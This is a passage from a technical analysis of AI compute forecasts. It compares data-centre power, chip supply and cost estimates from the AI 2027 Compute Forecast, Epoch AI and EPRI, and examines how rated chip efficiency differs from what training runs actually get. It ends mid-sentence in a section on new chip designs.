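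The site figures leave out cooling, whereas both forecasts include it. With Epoch's default PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Amazon, New Carlisle would need about 1.2 GW in total. At EPRI's growth rates, starting from 80 MW, the largest training run in November 2026 would need 340 to 560 MW, so New Carlisle could power two or three such runs at once. This capacity is compatible with the forecast, but it would be equally compatible with a largest run of 200 MW or 1 GW.

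Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site's 8-bit computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing by 2.3, the yearly growth factor for power, gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the 40% trend for leading chips. But Epoch estimated most of these capacities by multiplying a site's power by the efficiency of the chips it probably contains, so the division mostly recovers the efficiency that Epoch put in and offers little separate check on it.

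Sites already under construction are a more useful test of forecasts for the next few years. The largest that Epoch tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. That would be growth of only 1.6 times a year from Colossus 2 in June 2026. At EPRI's rates, the largest training run would need between 1.1 and 2.9 GW by then. Fairwater could power two runs of 1.1 GW, but no site on Epoch's list could power a run of 2.9 GW, so the developer would have to link several sites.

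## Do forecasts of chip supply and cost count them correctly?

Forecasts of chip supply and cost mostly include the gains from AI-specific design and count them once. The best-known supply forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. (An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the same processing performance as one Nvidia H100.) Dean's chip count for 2025 has held up well, but his power estimate for that year was about half of Epoch AI's later figure.

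### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean multiplies two yearly growth factors:

$$1.35 \times 1.65 \approx 2.2$$

The 1.65 is growth in the amount of AI silicon that factories produce. The 1.35, which Dean calls chip efficiency, is growth in performance density. Multiplying them is correct, because area times performance per unit of area gives performance.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
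| Performance density of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Capacity produced, in H100-equivalents | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Total stock, in H100-equivalents | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Data-centre power per H100-equivalent | 1,000 W | 750 W | 700 W | 550 W |
| Total power | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

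Dean expects production to be limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by the supply of that memory. He projects that raw capacity for both will double every year, then divides by 1.2 because better chips are harder to make. So the two growth factors aren't fully independent, and each gain in density reduces output somewhat.

The forecast of chip supply fits later data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total across five major vendors at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million by the end of 2025. Dean's figure for that date was 18 million. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, slightly faster than Dean's yearly production figures.

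Dean takes the 1.35 from a historical trend by Epoch AI. The closest match among Epoch's published rates is 36% annual growth in 16-bit speed per chip. That trend is not adjusted for chip size. If Dean used it, part of his 1.35 reflects chips getting bigger, which his production figures already include.

His own check does adjust for size. He projects that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, will be 6 times as fast as the H100 on 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in density, or 1.36 times a year over three years. But elsewhere he puts the H100's peak use in 2023–2024 and Rubin's in 2027–2028, four years apart. Over four years, the same gain is only 1.26 times a year, which would make average density after three years almost a fifth lower.

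Dean's trend captures continuing gains from design. Nvidia made the H100 and the B200 in the same class of manufacturing process, so he credits the B200's 1.25-fold gain in density to other improvements. For Rubin, he expects a 1.7-fold gain from a newer process and a 1.1-fold gain from other improvements. Over the two generations, design and other improvements therefore contribute a factor of about 1.4, and manufacturing contributes 1.7. He compares all the chips in 16-bit arithmetic, so the trend excludes gains from shorter number formats.

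### Area and watts

Dean reports energy efficiency in a separate table. Combining that table with his figures for speed and area shows how much the two kinds of efficiency differ.

| Relative to the H100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Silicon area | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Speed per unit of area | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Data-centre power | 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
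| Speed per watt | 1 | 1.47 | 1.81 |

Density grows faster because each unit of area draws nearly 40% more power in Rubin than in the H100.

A grid planner who took "chip efficiency" to mean performance per watt would underestimate power demand. Dean allows 1,000 watts for an H100 in a data centre. Dividing that by the 2027 density of 2.4 gives about 420 watts per H100-equivalent, but his own power figure is 550. For the 60 million H100-equivalents produced in 2027, the planner would expect 25 GW of new demand instead of 33 GW. The 8 GW shortfall is larger than the 6 GW that Epoch forecast for the biggest training run of 2030. The opposite mistake, using energy efficiency in place of density, would underestimate chip supply. Multiplying 25 million H100-sized chips by Rubin's energy efficiency of 1.81 gives 45 million H100-equivalents, a quarter too few.

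Dean makes neither mistake, though his energy figures aren't quite consistent. In a footnote, he assumes that performance per watt grows 1.26 times a year, following Epoch's trend, and predicts that Rubin will improve on Blackwell by proportionally more than Blackwell improved on the H100. But his table gives Rubin a gain of about 25% over the B200, or 12% a year. At 1.26 times a year, Rubin would be 2.3 times as efficient as the H100, and the chips produced in 2027 would need about 26 GW.

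The starting level caused a bigger error. Dean's total for 2025 is 15 GW, while Epoch AI later estimated about 30 GW. He used 1,000 watts per H100, far below the 1,700 that Epoch had calculated in 2024. He also underestimated Blackwell's efficiency. In its documentation, Epoch assigns 1,453 watts of computing equipment to each H100 and 2,090 to each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system. The Blackwell GPU is rated 2.53 times as fast, so it is about 1.76 times as efficient, well above Dean's 1.47. Underestimating that gain raised his power total, which offset some of the error from his low H100 figure.

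### Nvidia as a stand-in for every chip

Dean estimates that Nvidia supplied about 60% of AI computing capacity in 2023 and 2024, and he applies Nvidia's trend to the rest. He argues that chips such as Google's TPU depend on the same manufacturing advances at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips.

Shared manufacturing only loosely links the rates at which different companies' chips improve. Google attributes most of TPU v4's efficiency gain to design, and designers at different companies may improve at different rates. Even so, assuming equal rates can't distort a three-year forecast very much. If Nvidia's chips covered 60% of the silicon and improved 1.35 times a year while everyone else's improved 1.5 times, average density after three years would be about 15% higher than Dean's method predicts.

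Dean makes one allowance for specialisation. He expects AI companies to automate chip design in 2027 and produce a wave of chips for inference, so he raises that year's density from 2.2 to 2.4. This adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 100 million.

His specification for such a chip doesn't support the increase. The in-house inference chip he imagines for 2027 delivers 100 H100-equivalents from 60 H100s' worth of silicon, a density of 1.67, so making more of these chips would lower the average density. Their advantages are memory bandwidth, where each matches 200 H100s, and cost, at about $6,000 per H100-equivalent. Arithmetic per unit of area doesn't measure either advantage.

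### Rubin and the later forecasts

Dean notes that he hadn't yet incorporated the details of Rubin that Nvidia gave in March 2025. Nvidia claimed that a Rubin rack would have 3.3 times the 8-bit performance of a Blackwell rack with the same number of GPUs. A Rubin GPU would then equal about 8 H100s at 8 bits, while Dean projected 6 at 16 bits. Nvidia's claim doesn't show whether his figure was too low, because a manufacturer can speed up 8-bit arithmetic more than 16-bit arithmetic.

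His timing looks about right. He expected mass production in late 2026 and wide use in 2027. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has recently started shipping Rubin but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its July quarter.

The AI Futures Project appears to have since lowered its forecast that the world would reach 435 GW of AI computing by 2030. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws on the group's newer work. An earlier draft of its *Compute Forecast* gave the group's updated figure as 300 GW. The published version forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 2.2 times today to 1.25 times, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips.

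A forecast in gigawatts leaves out performance per watt, so a forecaster has to factor it in to estimate computing capacity. Growth from 30 GW to 370 GW is about 12-fold, but if performance per watt also rose by a factor of 1.3 a year for five years, computing capacity would grow about 46-fold. To get from lithography machines to gigawatts in the first place, a forecaster also needs the power drawn per unit of silicon, which rises by nearly 40% between the H100 and Rubin, according to Dean's figures.

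### Counting in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI counts custom chips in these totals as H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 × 10¹² operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 × 10¹², so it counts as 0.66 of an H100.

The conversion to H100-equivalents already includes any rated speed a custom chip gains from its design, so a forecaster who works from such a total shouldn't add a further gain for specialisation. The conversion also captures changes in which chips companies buy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Unit shipments rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while computing capacity doubled, so the average TPU shipped became about 20% more powerful in three months. A forecast based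 only on the trend in chip designs would miss much of that increase.

Dean's definition requires a chip to have at least about a quarter of an H100's performance. Strictly applied, it would exclude some small custom chips, such as Amazon's Trainium1, which has around a fifth. Excluding them would have little effect on the total, and Dean's estimates of non-Nvidia supply include Amazon's chips anyway.

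A chip's count in H100-equivalents depends on the number format used for the comparison, unless the chip, like the H100, doubles its speed from 16 bits to 8. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point circuits, and comparing its 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed would give 0.16 of an H100. Comparing both at 16 bits gives 0.32. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* also uses 0.32, converting 147,645 A100s into 46,554 H100-equivalents.

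Newer chips raise the opposite problem. Nvidia's GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. Epoch's study of chip prices multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format used, and by that measure a GB300 in its best format is worth roughly 4 H100s. Dean defines his unit in a similar way, using the "total processing performance" of US export rules. The H100 scores about 15,800, which is its 16-bit speed in trillions of operations per second (989) times 16. But in practice he enters 16-bit speeds, so his totals leave out any gain from 4-bit arithmetic. Updating his forecast with best-format scores would make supply appear to jump even if factory output hadn't changed.

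Fleets can also compare very differently in H100-equivalents and in gigawatts. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world AI computing at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips are less efficient. Those shares imply that China gets around 40% as much rated performance per watt as the rest of the world.

OpenAI discloses its capacity in gigawatts, and that capacity grew about 3.2-fold in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents grew about 4.4-fold, from 386,000 to 1.7 million. Epoch calculated the H100-equivalents from the power figures by assuming that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia sold, so their faster growth isn't independent evidence of an efficiency gain.

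### Epoch's chip estimate for 2030

Epoch AI also forecast chip supply in its 2024 analysis of scaling. It expected production of GPU dies to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and memory as in Dean's forecast. Its median estimate was that one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median would be enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Dean's figure of 100 million is for the whole world's stock at the end of 2027.

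Epoch says the estimate allows for better hardware, and a rough reconstruction suggests the allowance is large. Epoch projects that factories will have made between 10 and 37 million advanced wafers by 2030, with about 20% going to data-centre GPUs. Using the geometric mean of that range and Dean's figure of 28 working H100-sized chips per wafer, this comes to about 108 million such chips worldwide. Epoch assumes that a single developer owns 10% to 40% of the stock and uses about 80% of its share for training, which leaves around 17 million chips, again using the geometric mean. To match 100 million H100s, they would need about 6 times the H100's performance per unit of area.

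At Dean's 1.35 a year, the newest chips would take six years to improve that much, and the average chip in use would be older. A gain of that size means Epoch's estimate can't have left out design gains by holding chips at today's performance. It doesn't prove that Epoch was too optimistic, because multiplying midpoints is a crude way to reproduce a simulation.

Uncertainty about production affects the forecast more than uncertainty about density growth. Over six years, output multiplies by about 5 if it grows 30% a year and by 64 if it grows 100% a year, a 13-fold difference. Raising density growth from a factor of 1.26 to 1.35 a year changes the result by a factor of only 1.5. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch extrapolated for 2030 would need just under 20 million H100-equivalents, and the median supply would be more than enough for it even if chips improved half as much as Epoch assumed.

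Number format also matters when converting a number of chips into FLOP. A training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 100 million H100-equivalents requires 9 × 10²¹ FLOP from each. At 40% utilisation, that takes about 260 days with 16-bit numbers or 130 days with 8-bit numbers. Both durations are within the two to nine months that Epoch assumes a run lasts.

### Google's cost advantage

Cost forecasts depend on a chip's price as well as its speed, and custom chips have a much larger advantage on price. Dean estimates that Google spent about $22,000 on AI servers for each H100-equivalent it added in 2024, compared with $36,000 to $39,000 for Meta, Amazon, xAI and Microsoft. He attributes the difference to Google's TPUs.

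The estimate divides reported spending by Dean's own figures for capacity, so it depends on those figures being accurate. If Google had added 800,000 H100-equivalents instead of a million, its cost per H100-equivalent would have been $27,500. Custom chips also didn't guarantee savings. Amazon and Meta had their own designs, at an earlier stage of development, but paid about as much as Microsoft and xAI, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia.

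Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips help show where the saving comes from. The prices below are from its methodology for chip sales, and the figures for performance per megawatt are mostly from its documentation on chip users.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Estimated price | Price per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents per MW of computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | $26,000 | $26,000 | 690 |
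| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | $37,000 | $15,000 | 1,210 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | $4,100 | $4,400 | 1,010 (recent TPUs combined) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | $4,000 | $6,000 | 750 |

Per H100-equivalent, customers pay about 3.3 times as much for a GB200 as Google pays for a TPU v6e. Most of that gap comes from the higher margin on the GB200. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU costs about $1,750 to make, and Google pays 2.3 times that. A B200, the GPU inside the GB200, costs about $6,400 to make, and the GB200's price per GPU is 5.8 times that, although the price may also cover some server parts. The B200's production cost per H100-equivalent is only about 1.35 times the TPU's.

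The saving in electricity is smaller still. Epoch AI rates Google's recent TPUs at only 7% more performance per megawatt than a mixture of H100s and Blackwell GPUs, and the GB200 beats them. Trainium2 costs less than half as much as a GB200 for the same rated performance but uses about 60% more power. Anyone who converted these price advantages into energy savings would seriously underestimate the power that custom chips need. (The TPU figure does rest on rated power and a server overhead borrowed from Nvidia's systems.)

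Dean expects Google's cost advantage to shrink as Blackwell lowers costs for Nvidia's customers. For 2025 he projects $20,000 per H100-equivalent for Google and $22,000 to $23,000 for the others. In his forecast, operations per dollar grow about 1.4-fold a year over the whole period. Dividing his projected 3.4-fold yearly growth in the leading company's computing capacity by 1.4 gives 2.4-fold yearly growth in its spending.

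Dean bases the 1.4 figure partly on the B200, which is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and 1.3 times the price. He expects slower improvement in 2027 because competition for chips will push prices up, so the cost forecast could be wrong even if chip design advances on schedule.

### Cotra's forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, known as the biological anchors report, used operations per dollar from the start. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, partly by comparison with biological systems such as the brain, and then estimated when someone could afford it. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a later review of such forecasts, she assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow about 32% a year, and level off after a millionfold improvement by 2100.

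Cotra included specialisation explicitly. To show how hardware could improve about 144-fold in roughly 20 years, she combined these factors:

$$\underbrace{3}_{\text{transistors}} \times \underbrace{6}_{\text{AI-specific design}} \times \underbrace{2 \times 2 \times 2}_{\text{cheaper production and sale}} = 144$$

The factor of 6 covers low-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips. It accounts for 36% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and one of the factors of 2 also includes some further specialisation. Cotra used the breakdown to explain where the improvement might come from and didn't also multiply it into the trend, so nothing is counted twice. Together, the factors fall somewhat short of her headline rate of doubling every 2.5 years, which would give a 256-fold gain over 20 years.

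She thought this was probably the least informed part of her model, but her rate almost matches the 33% a year that Epoch later found for GPUs sold from 2006 to 2021. It is well below the 49% for AI chips sold since 2023, though prices and buyers' choices affected that figure too.

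## How far does rated performance per watt differ from what a training run gets?

Based on the rated power of the whole site, a training run on H100s gets roughly a seventh of the chip's rated operations per joule. Machines draw less than their rated power, so the run gets somewhat more operations from each joule it actually uses. Neither gap affects a forecast of growth as long as the gap stays the same size.

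### From the grid to a useful operation

A watt is a joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same measure. At 16 bits, the H100 is rated at about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. EPRI lists the reasons a real run gets less. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, and a large cluster needs about 1,500 watts per GPU. Large AI sites have a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total site power divided by the power used by computing equipment) of 1.1 to 1.3, and most large runs achieve 30–40% utilisation. The table uses the midpoints of these ranges, a PUE of 1.2 and 35% utilisation.

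| Stage | Rated power per H100 | FLOP per joule, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone, at peak speed | 700 W | 1.41 × 10¹² |
| In a server | 1,275 W | 0.78 × 10¹² |
| In a large cluster | 1,500 W | 0.66 × 10¹² |
| With cooling and power distribution (PUE 1.2) | 1,800 W | 0.55 × 10¹² |
| At 35% utilisation | 1,800 W | 0.19 × 10¹² |

A training run gets 14% of the rated performance per watt. It would get 17% with the best values in EPRI's ranges and 11% with the worst. Other equipment multiplies the power needed by 2.6, and unused arithmetic capacity multiplies it by a similar factor, 2.9.

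The PUE step may count some cooling twice. EPRI supports its 1,500 watts by noting that xAI's Memphis site draws 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, and a whole-site figure would normally include cooling. If this one does, the site needs 1,500 watts per GPU instead of 1,800, and the run gets 0.23 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

### Measured power

All the power figures in that table are ratings. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares them with measurements from two places. Brookhaven National Laboratory measured the power draw of one air-cooled server with eight H100s. Sustainable Metal Cloud (SMC), a cloud company that cools its servers by immersing them in liquid, measured up to 64 similar machines.

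| Workload | Servers | Average power per server | Share of 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, training | 1 | 7.8 kW | 76% |
| GPT-3 175B, training | 64 | 7.7 kW | 75% |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuning | 8 | 7.7 kW | 76% |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuning | 64 | 5.9 kW | 58% |
| ResNet (images), 4,096 per batch | 1 | 5.8 kW | 56% |
| ResNet (images), 512 per batch | 1 | 4.6 kW | 45% |

No workload averaged more than 76% of the server's rated power. Even a stress test that ran the GPUs and CPUs at full load used only 8.4 kW, or 82%. An idle server used 1.8 kW.

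Multiplying the server's rated power by the hours of a run therefore overestimates the energy used. For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, Newkirk and colleagues calculate 68 gigawatt-hours from the rating and 49 from their model of measured power. Using only the GPUs' ratings underestimates the energy of heavy workloads, because a server's eight 700-watt GPUs add up to only 5.6 kW. Across the workloads in the study, the average error was 37% with the server rating and 27% with the GPU rating.

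If the rest of the site also draws 76% of its rated power, the run in the first table gets about 0.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule consumed, or 18% of the chip's rated figure. That is the right figure for calculating an electricity bill, but a grid operator also has to plan for peaks. Power demand fluctuates during training because thousands of chips wait for each other and then resume together. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the demand of a cluster of 80,000 chips could swing by about 24 MW, almost a quarter of its servers' rated power, within 20 milliseconds.

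The largest system measured had 512 GPUs, while the largest training runs use 100,000 or more, and bigger clusters may behave differently. Still, the heaviest workloads used nearly the same power per server at both sites, despite different cooling and CPUs.

A standard method exists for such measurements, but few companies use it for training. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes how participants in the MLPerf benchmark can report energy as well as speed. They add up the energy that servers and network switches use during training, leaving out cooling, separate storage servers and data preparation. They read the servers' power from their own monitoring systems and may estimate the switches' share. Only 12 of the 1,841 results the paper analyses are for training.

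The first MLPerf Training results with power data came out in June 2024 (Kanter, 2024). A year later, MLCommons (2025), the consortium that runs the benchmark, reported Lenovo's first power submissions in a round with 201 performance results. Version 6.0 followed in June 2026 (MLCommons, 2026). In that round, systems with GB300 chips trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems of the same size, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. That speedup can't be converted into a gain in performance per watt without knowing how much power both systems drew.

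For Blackwell chips, the measurements cover only the GPU boards. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested B200s and B300s in eight-GPU servers at two sites. In training, the B200 drew 93% of its rated power on a large image transformer and 58% on ResNet. These figures aren't comparable with the H100's 76%, which is for whole servers, so they don't show whether the gap between rated and actual power has changed between generations.

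### When the gap changes the growth rate

Let *k* be the share of rated efficiency that a run gets, about 0.14 in the H100 example. If *k* stays the same, delivered efficiency grows exactly as fast as rated efficiency. If it changes from *k*₀ to *k*_T over *T* years, the yearly growth factor becomes

$$g_{\text{delivered}} = g_{\text{rated}} \times \left(\frac{k_T}{k_0}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose rated efficiency grows 28% a year and utilisation rises from 35% to 45% over five years. The rise in utilisation adds about 5% a year, which compounds with the rated growth, so delivered efficiency grows about 35% a year. The extra growth ends when utilisation stops rising.

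EPRI calculates how much efficiency would improve if each loss were eliminated. Removing all server overhead would roughly double efficiency, which is as much as chips normally gain in two to three years. A perfect PUE of 1 would reduce power by about 9% at Google and up to 20% at less efficient companies. Full utilisation would multiply efficiency by about 2.5. All three together would multiply it by about 6, but that would require a data centre with no CPUs, networking or cooling, and chips that never sat idle.

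Of these losses, the overhead measured by PUE has clearly fallen, but little is left to remove. EPRI cites a fall in the data-centre industry's average PUE from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, which raised efficiency by about 3% a year. Google is already at 1.1, so removing its remaining overhead would bring a one-time gain of at most 10%. PUE also depends on what counts as computing equipment. The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied contain 12 fan modules, whose power counts as computing because it passes through the server's meter. A site that replaces the fans with liquid cooling can use less power in total and still report a higher PUE, because the pumps count as cooling.

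EPRI considers it unclear whether server overhead will shrink with newer chips and assumes that it stays the same. It also assumes constant utilisation, because the upward trend in Epoch's data isn't statistically significant. Utilisation could still rise, however. The small training runs in *Deep Ignorance* reached 56%, and if the largest runs climbed from 35% to that level in five years, their utilisation would rise by about 10% a year. Their energy efficiency would improve almost as fast, because busy servers already draw most of their maximum power.

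But larger clusters make high utilisation harder to achieve. The power results for fine-tuning Llama 70B illustrate this in cases where a company spread the same job over more machines.

| Servers (eight H100s each) | Training time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 3.4 kWh |
| 8 | about 5 minutes | 5.4 kWh |
| 64 | about 2 minutes | 12.1 kWh |

With 64 times as many chips, the job finished about 17 times as fast and used 3.6 times as much energy. *MLPerf Power* attributes the extra energy to chips spending more time communicating and to the network switches that connect them. This is an extreme case, because a two-minute job can't keep 512 GPUs busy. Each chip in a frontier run has far more work to do, but there are also many more chips to coordinate.

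Settings within a single server can matter just as much. Two runs at Brookhaven trained ResNet on the same chips, so their rated efficiency was the same. The run with 512 images per batch used 123 kWh, and the run with 4,096 used 30 kWh. The larger batch raised the server's power draw by a quarter but finished the work in a fifth of the time.

Software also changes the gap after a chip goes on sale. *MLPerf Power* compared inference results from identical data-centre hardware in successive rounds and found that efficiency improved in 89% of cases, and by more than half in 18%. New chips start with immature software. Zand and colleagues found that two servers with identical B300s differed by a factor of 2.1 in how long a language model took to begin its answer, because one ran a development version of the software. Comparing a new chip in its first months with an old one after years of tuning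 will therefore understate the hardware's progress. But if every generation goes through the same cycle, this doesn't affect the long-run growth rate.

### Twenty-five times or 1.6 times?

Nvidia's claim that the B200 is 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100 applies to certain inference workloads. The B200's rated performance per watt at 16 bits is only about 1.6 times the H100's, but the two figures can both be correct because they compare different work. Other published gains vary just as widely.

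| Comparison | Work and number format | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| B200 over H100, Nvidia's claim | Selected inference workloads | 25 |
| B200 over H100, specifications | Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 1.6 |
| Later over early MLPerf results | Inference with GPT-J and Llama 2 | over 100 |
| B300 over B200, measured | ViT-Large (image transformer), 16-bit inference | 1.11 |
| B300 over B200, measured | ConvNeXt (convolutional image network), 16-bit inference | 0.33 |

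The number format explains part of the factor of 25. The B200 is roughly four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so running it at 4 bits and the H100 at 16 would raise the gain from 1.6 to 6.4. If the H100 ran at 8 bits, which doubles its speed, the gain would be 3.2. The remaining factor of 4 to 8 has to come from the workload and how well each system handles it.

Inference can easily produce a factor that large. A chatbot has to answer quickly, which limits how many requests a chip can process together. With small batches, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A system with faster memory and faster links between chips can perform far better even if its arithmetic is only slightly more efficient. Response-time limits had a similar effect in Google's tests of its first TPU.

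Baselines matter even more in the MLPerf results. Efficiency on the GPT-J and Llama 2 benchmarks rose more than a hundredfold within a few rounds of their introduction, far more than chips could have improved in that time. *MLPerf Power* attributes the rise to companies' attention to language models. The first results for a new benchmark set a low baseline, so the size of the later gain depends on how low those results were.

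EPRI argues that forecasts of large training runs should compare chips at peak speed, because developers tune those runs heavily for performance. That is sound for frontier training, but ordinary users can fall far short of a chip's specifications. The B300's rated efficiency at 16 bits is within a few per cent of the B200's, but in tests by Zand and colleagues it processed 11% more images per joule than the B200 with ViT-Large and only a third as many with ConvNeXt. It also trained a weather model, a transformer with three-dimensional input, at about an eighth of the B200's speed.

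The B300 drew just 36% of its rated board power on ConvNeXt, so it was idle much of the time. ConvNeXt consists of many small operations, and the delays could have come from the time needed to start each one or from untuned software. Zand and colleagues could not tell which. Both chips drew more than 90% of their rated power on ViT-Large, which runs a few large matrix multiplications, as language-model training mostly does.

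Measured gains from shorter number formats also fall short of the rated doubling. In MLPerf's stricter test with the language model BERT, early entrants used 16-bit numbers and were about half as efficient as in the looser test, which allowed 8-bit integers. Later entrants used FP8 and reached about 85% of their efficiency in the looser test, 1.7 times the earlier proportion. On the B200, Zand and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated text no faster in FP8 than in BF16, a 16-bit format. Both results are for inference, and the second comes from single runs with immature software, so neither establishes the gain for training.

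### Missing power data for custom chips

The estimate that the efficiency of whole supercomputers grows by a factor of 1.34 a year depends on a power rating for each chip. Pilz and colleagues could not find a rating for every chip in their data. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, lists Google's TPU v5p and some Chinese chips among those without one.

The dataset's power estimates for most systems also rely on figures for Nvidia's servers. According to its documentation, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover CPUs, switches and storage, regardless of who made the chip. That factor is the H100 server's 1,275 watts per GPU divided by the GPU's rated 700 watts. The published study used 2.03, also based on Nvidia's H100 server. Replacing 2.03 with 1.82 lowers the estimated power of every system by 10% but doesn't change the growth rate of those estimates.

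Applying the same overhead factor to all chips distorts the trend if custom chips need a different amount of overhead and their share of the fleet is growing. In the earlier example, a shift to custom chips with a 1.5-fold advantage added 2.6% a year to the fleet's average efficiency. If that advantage holds for whole systems, but the estimate uses a factor of 1.82 when the custom chips' true factor is 1.5, it overstates their power use, and the shift appears to add only 1.4% a year. If their true factor is 2.2, the estimate understates their power use, and the shift appears to add 3.7%.

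The direction of this bias is uncertain because little public data exists on the overhead of modern custom systems. Google's first TPU drew so little power that the host server accounted for more than half of the total, which would put the overhead factor (total power divided by chip power) above 2. Later TPUs draw much more, so the same host would add proportionally less.

The dataset leaves out custom chips, so it understates how quickly the fleet's efficiency improves if those chips' share of the fleet or their efficiency advantage is growing.

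Comparing Google's measured power for TPU v4 with a GPU's rated power would overstate the TPU's advantage in performance per watt. H100 servers at their busiest draw about three quarters of their rated power, so at server level the overstatement could be about a third.

Some entries in the dataset can't be used to test the trend. When Epoch AI knows a system's power capacity but not its chips, it sometimes estimates computing speed from the efficiency of the chips it considers most likely. For systems planned several years ahead, it assumes that efficiency keeps improving by 1.26 times a year. A trend fitted to those systems would partly reproduce that assumption.

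## Could new chip designs break the trend?

New chip designs probably won't break the efficiency trend for training before about 2028. Several run trained models far faster than GPUs, but they mainly relieve a bottleneck that matters much less in training. A new design could still bring a large jump after 2028. When matrix units arrived, though, efficiency jumped once and then kept growing at about its old rate.

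### The case against a single trend line

In 2026, the chip engineer Farhan Shafiq and Katherine Biewer, who researches the governance of computing, argued that forecasters can no longer extrapolate one trend line for AI hardware. Their first point is that even well-tuned work uses only about half of a chip's peak speed, so better software or a better arrangement of machines can add usable computing power without raising the chip's rated speed.

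Chip designs are diverging. GPUs and TPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on separate chips next to the processor. Groq and Cerebras put the memory on the processor itself. d-Matrix's chips do arithmetic inside or beside the memory, and Taalas builds the weights of one model into the chip's circuits.

The usual measures are hard to compare across such designs. Groq's chip has no HBM, so it would count as zero in a trend of HBM bandwidth, but its on-chip memory delivers about 150 terabytes a second, which Shafiq and Biewer put at roughly 15 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. They object to counting FLOP for a similar reason. FuriosaAI, another chip company, builds its processor around tensor contractions, a generalisation of matrix multiplication, and Shafiq and Biewer argue that an operation on this processor does more computation per unit of data.

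They conclude that a single line through all these chips will be misleading, and that each class of design needs its own model. Each model would track the bottleneck in that class's design, manufacturing or deployment and estimate the effect of removing it. They also expect AI tools to make new designs cheaper to develop. They cite Nvidia's Dally, who said that moving a library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU.

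This argument is stronger for inference than for training. Utilisation is a separate factor in the identity for training compute, so a forecaster can update it to reflect the gap between delivered and peak speed and keep the efficiency trend. The objection to FLOP is weaker. A multiplication inside a tensor contraction is still one multiplication. If FuriosaAI's chip fetches data less often for each one, it will draw less power or achieve higher utilisation, and the identity already includes both.

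Shafiq and Biewer also concede that GPU-based designs will probably dominate until 2028, and that extrapolating from them may cause no large errors before then. Their warning is mainly about longer-term forecasts.

### Why the savings are larger in inference

Most of the new designs save energy by moving data over shorter distances. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical energy use for modern chips: about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 to send one bit across a chip, and about 5 to read one bit from separate memory. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 80 picojoules from separate memory and about 10 from the far side of the same chip.

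How much this matters depends on how often the chip uses a weight each time it fetches one. Suppose each fetch serves *B* tokens, and each token needs one multiplication and one addition. The energy per operation, in picojoules, is then

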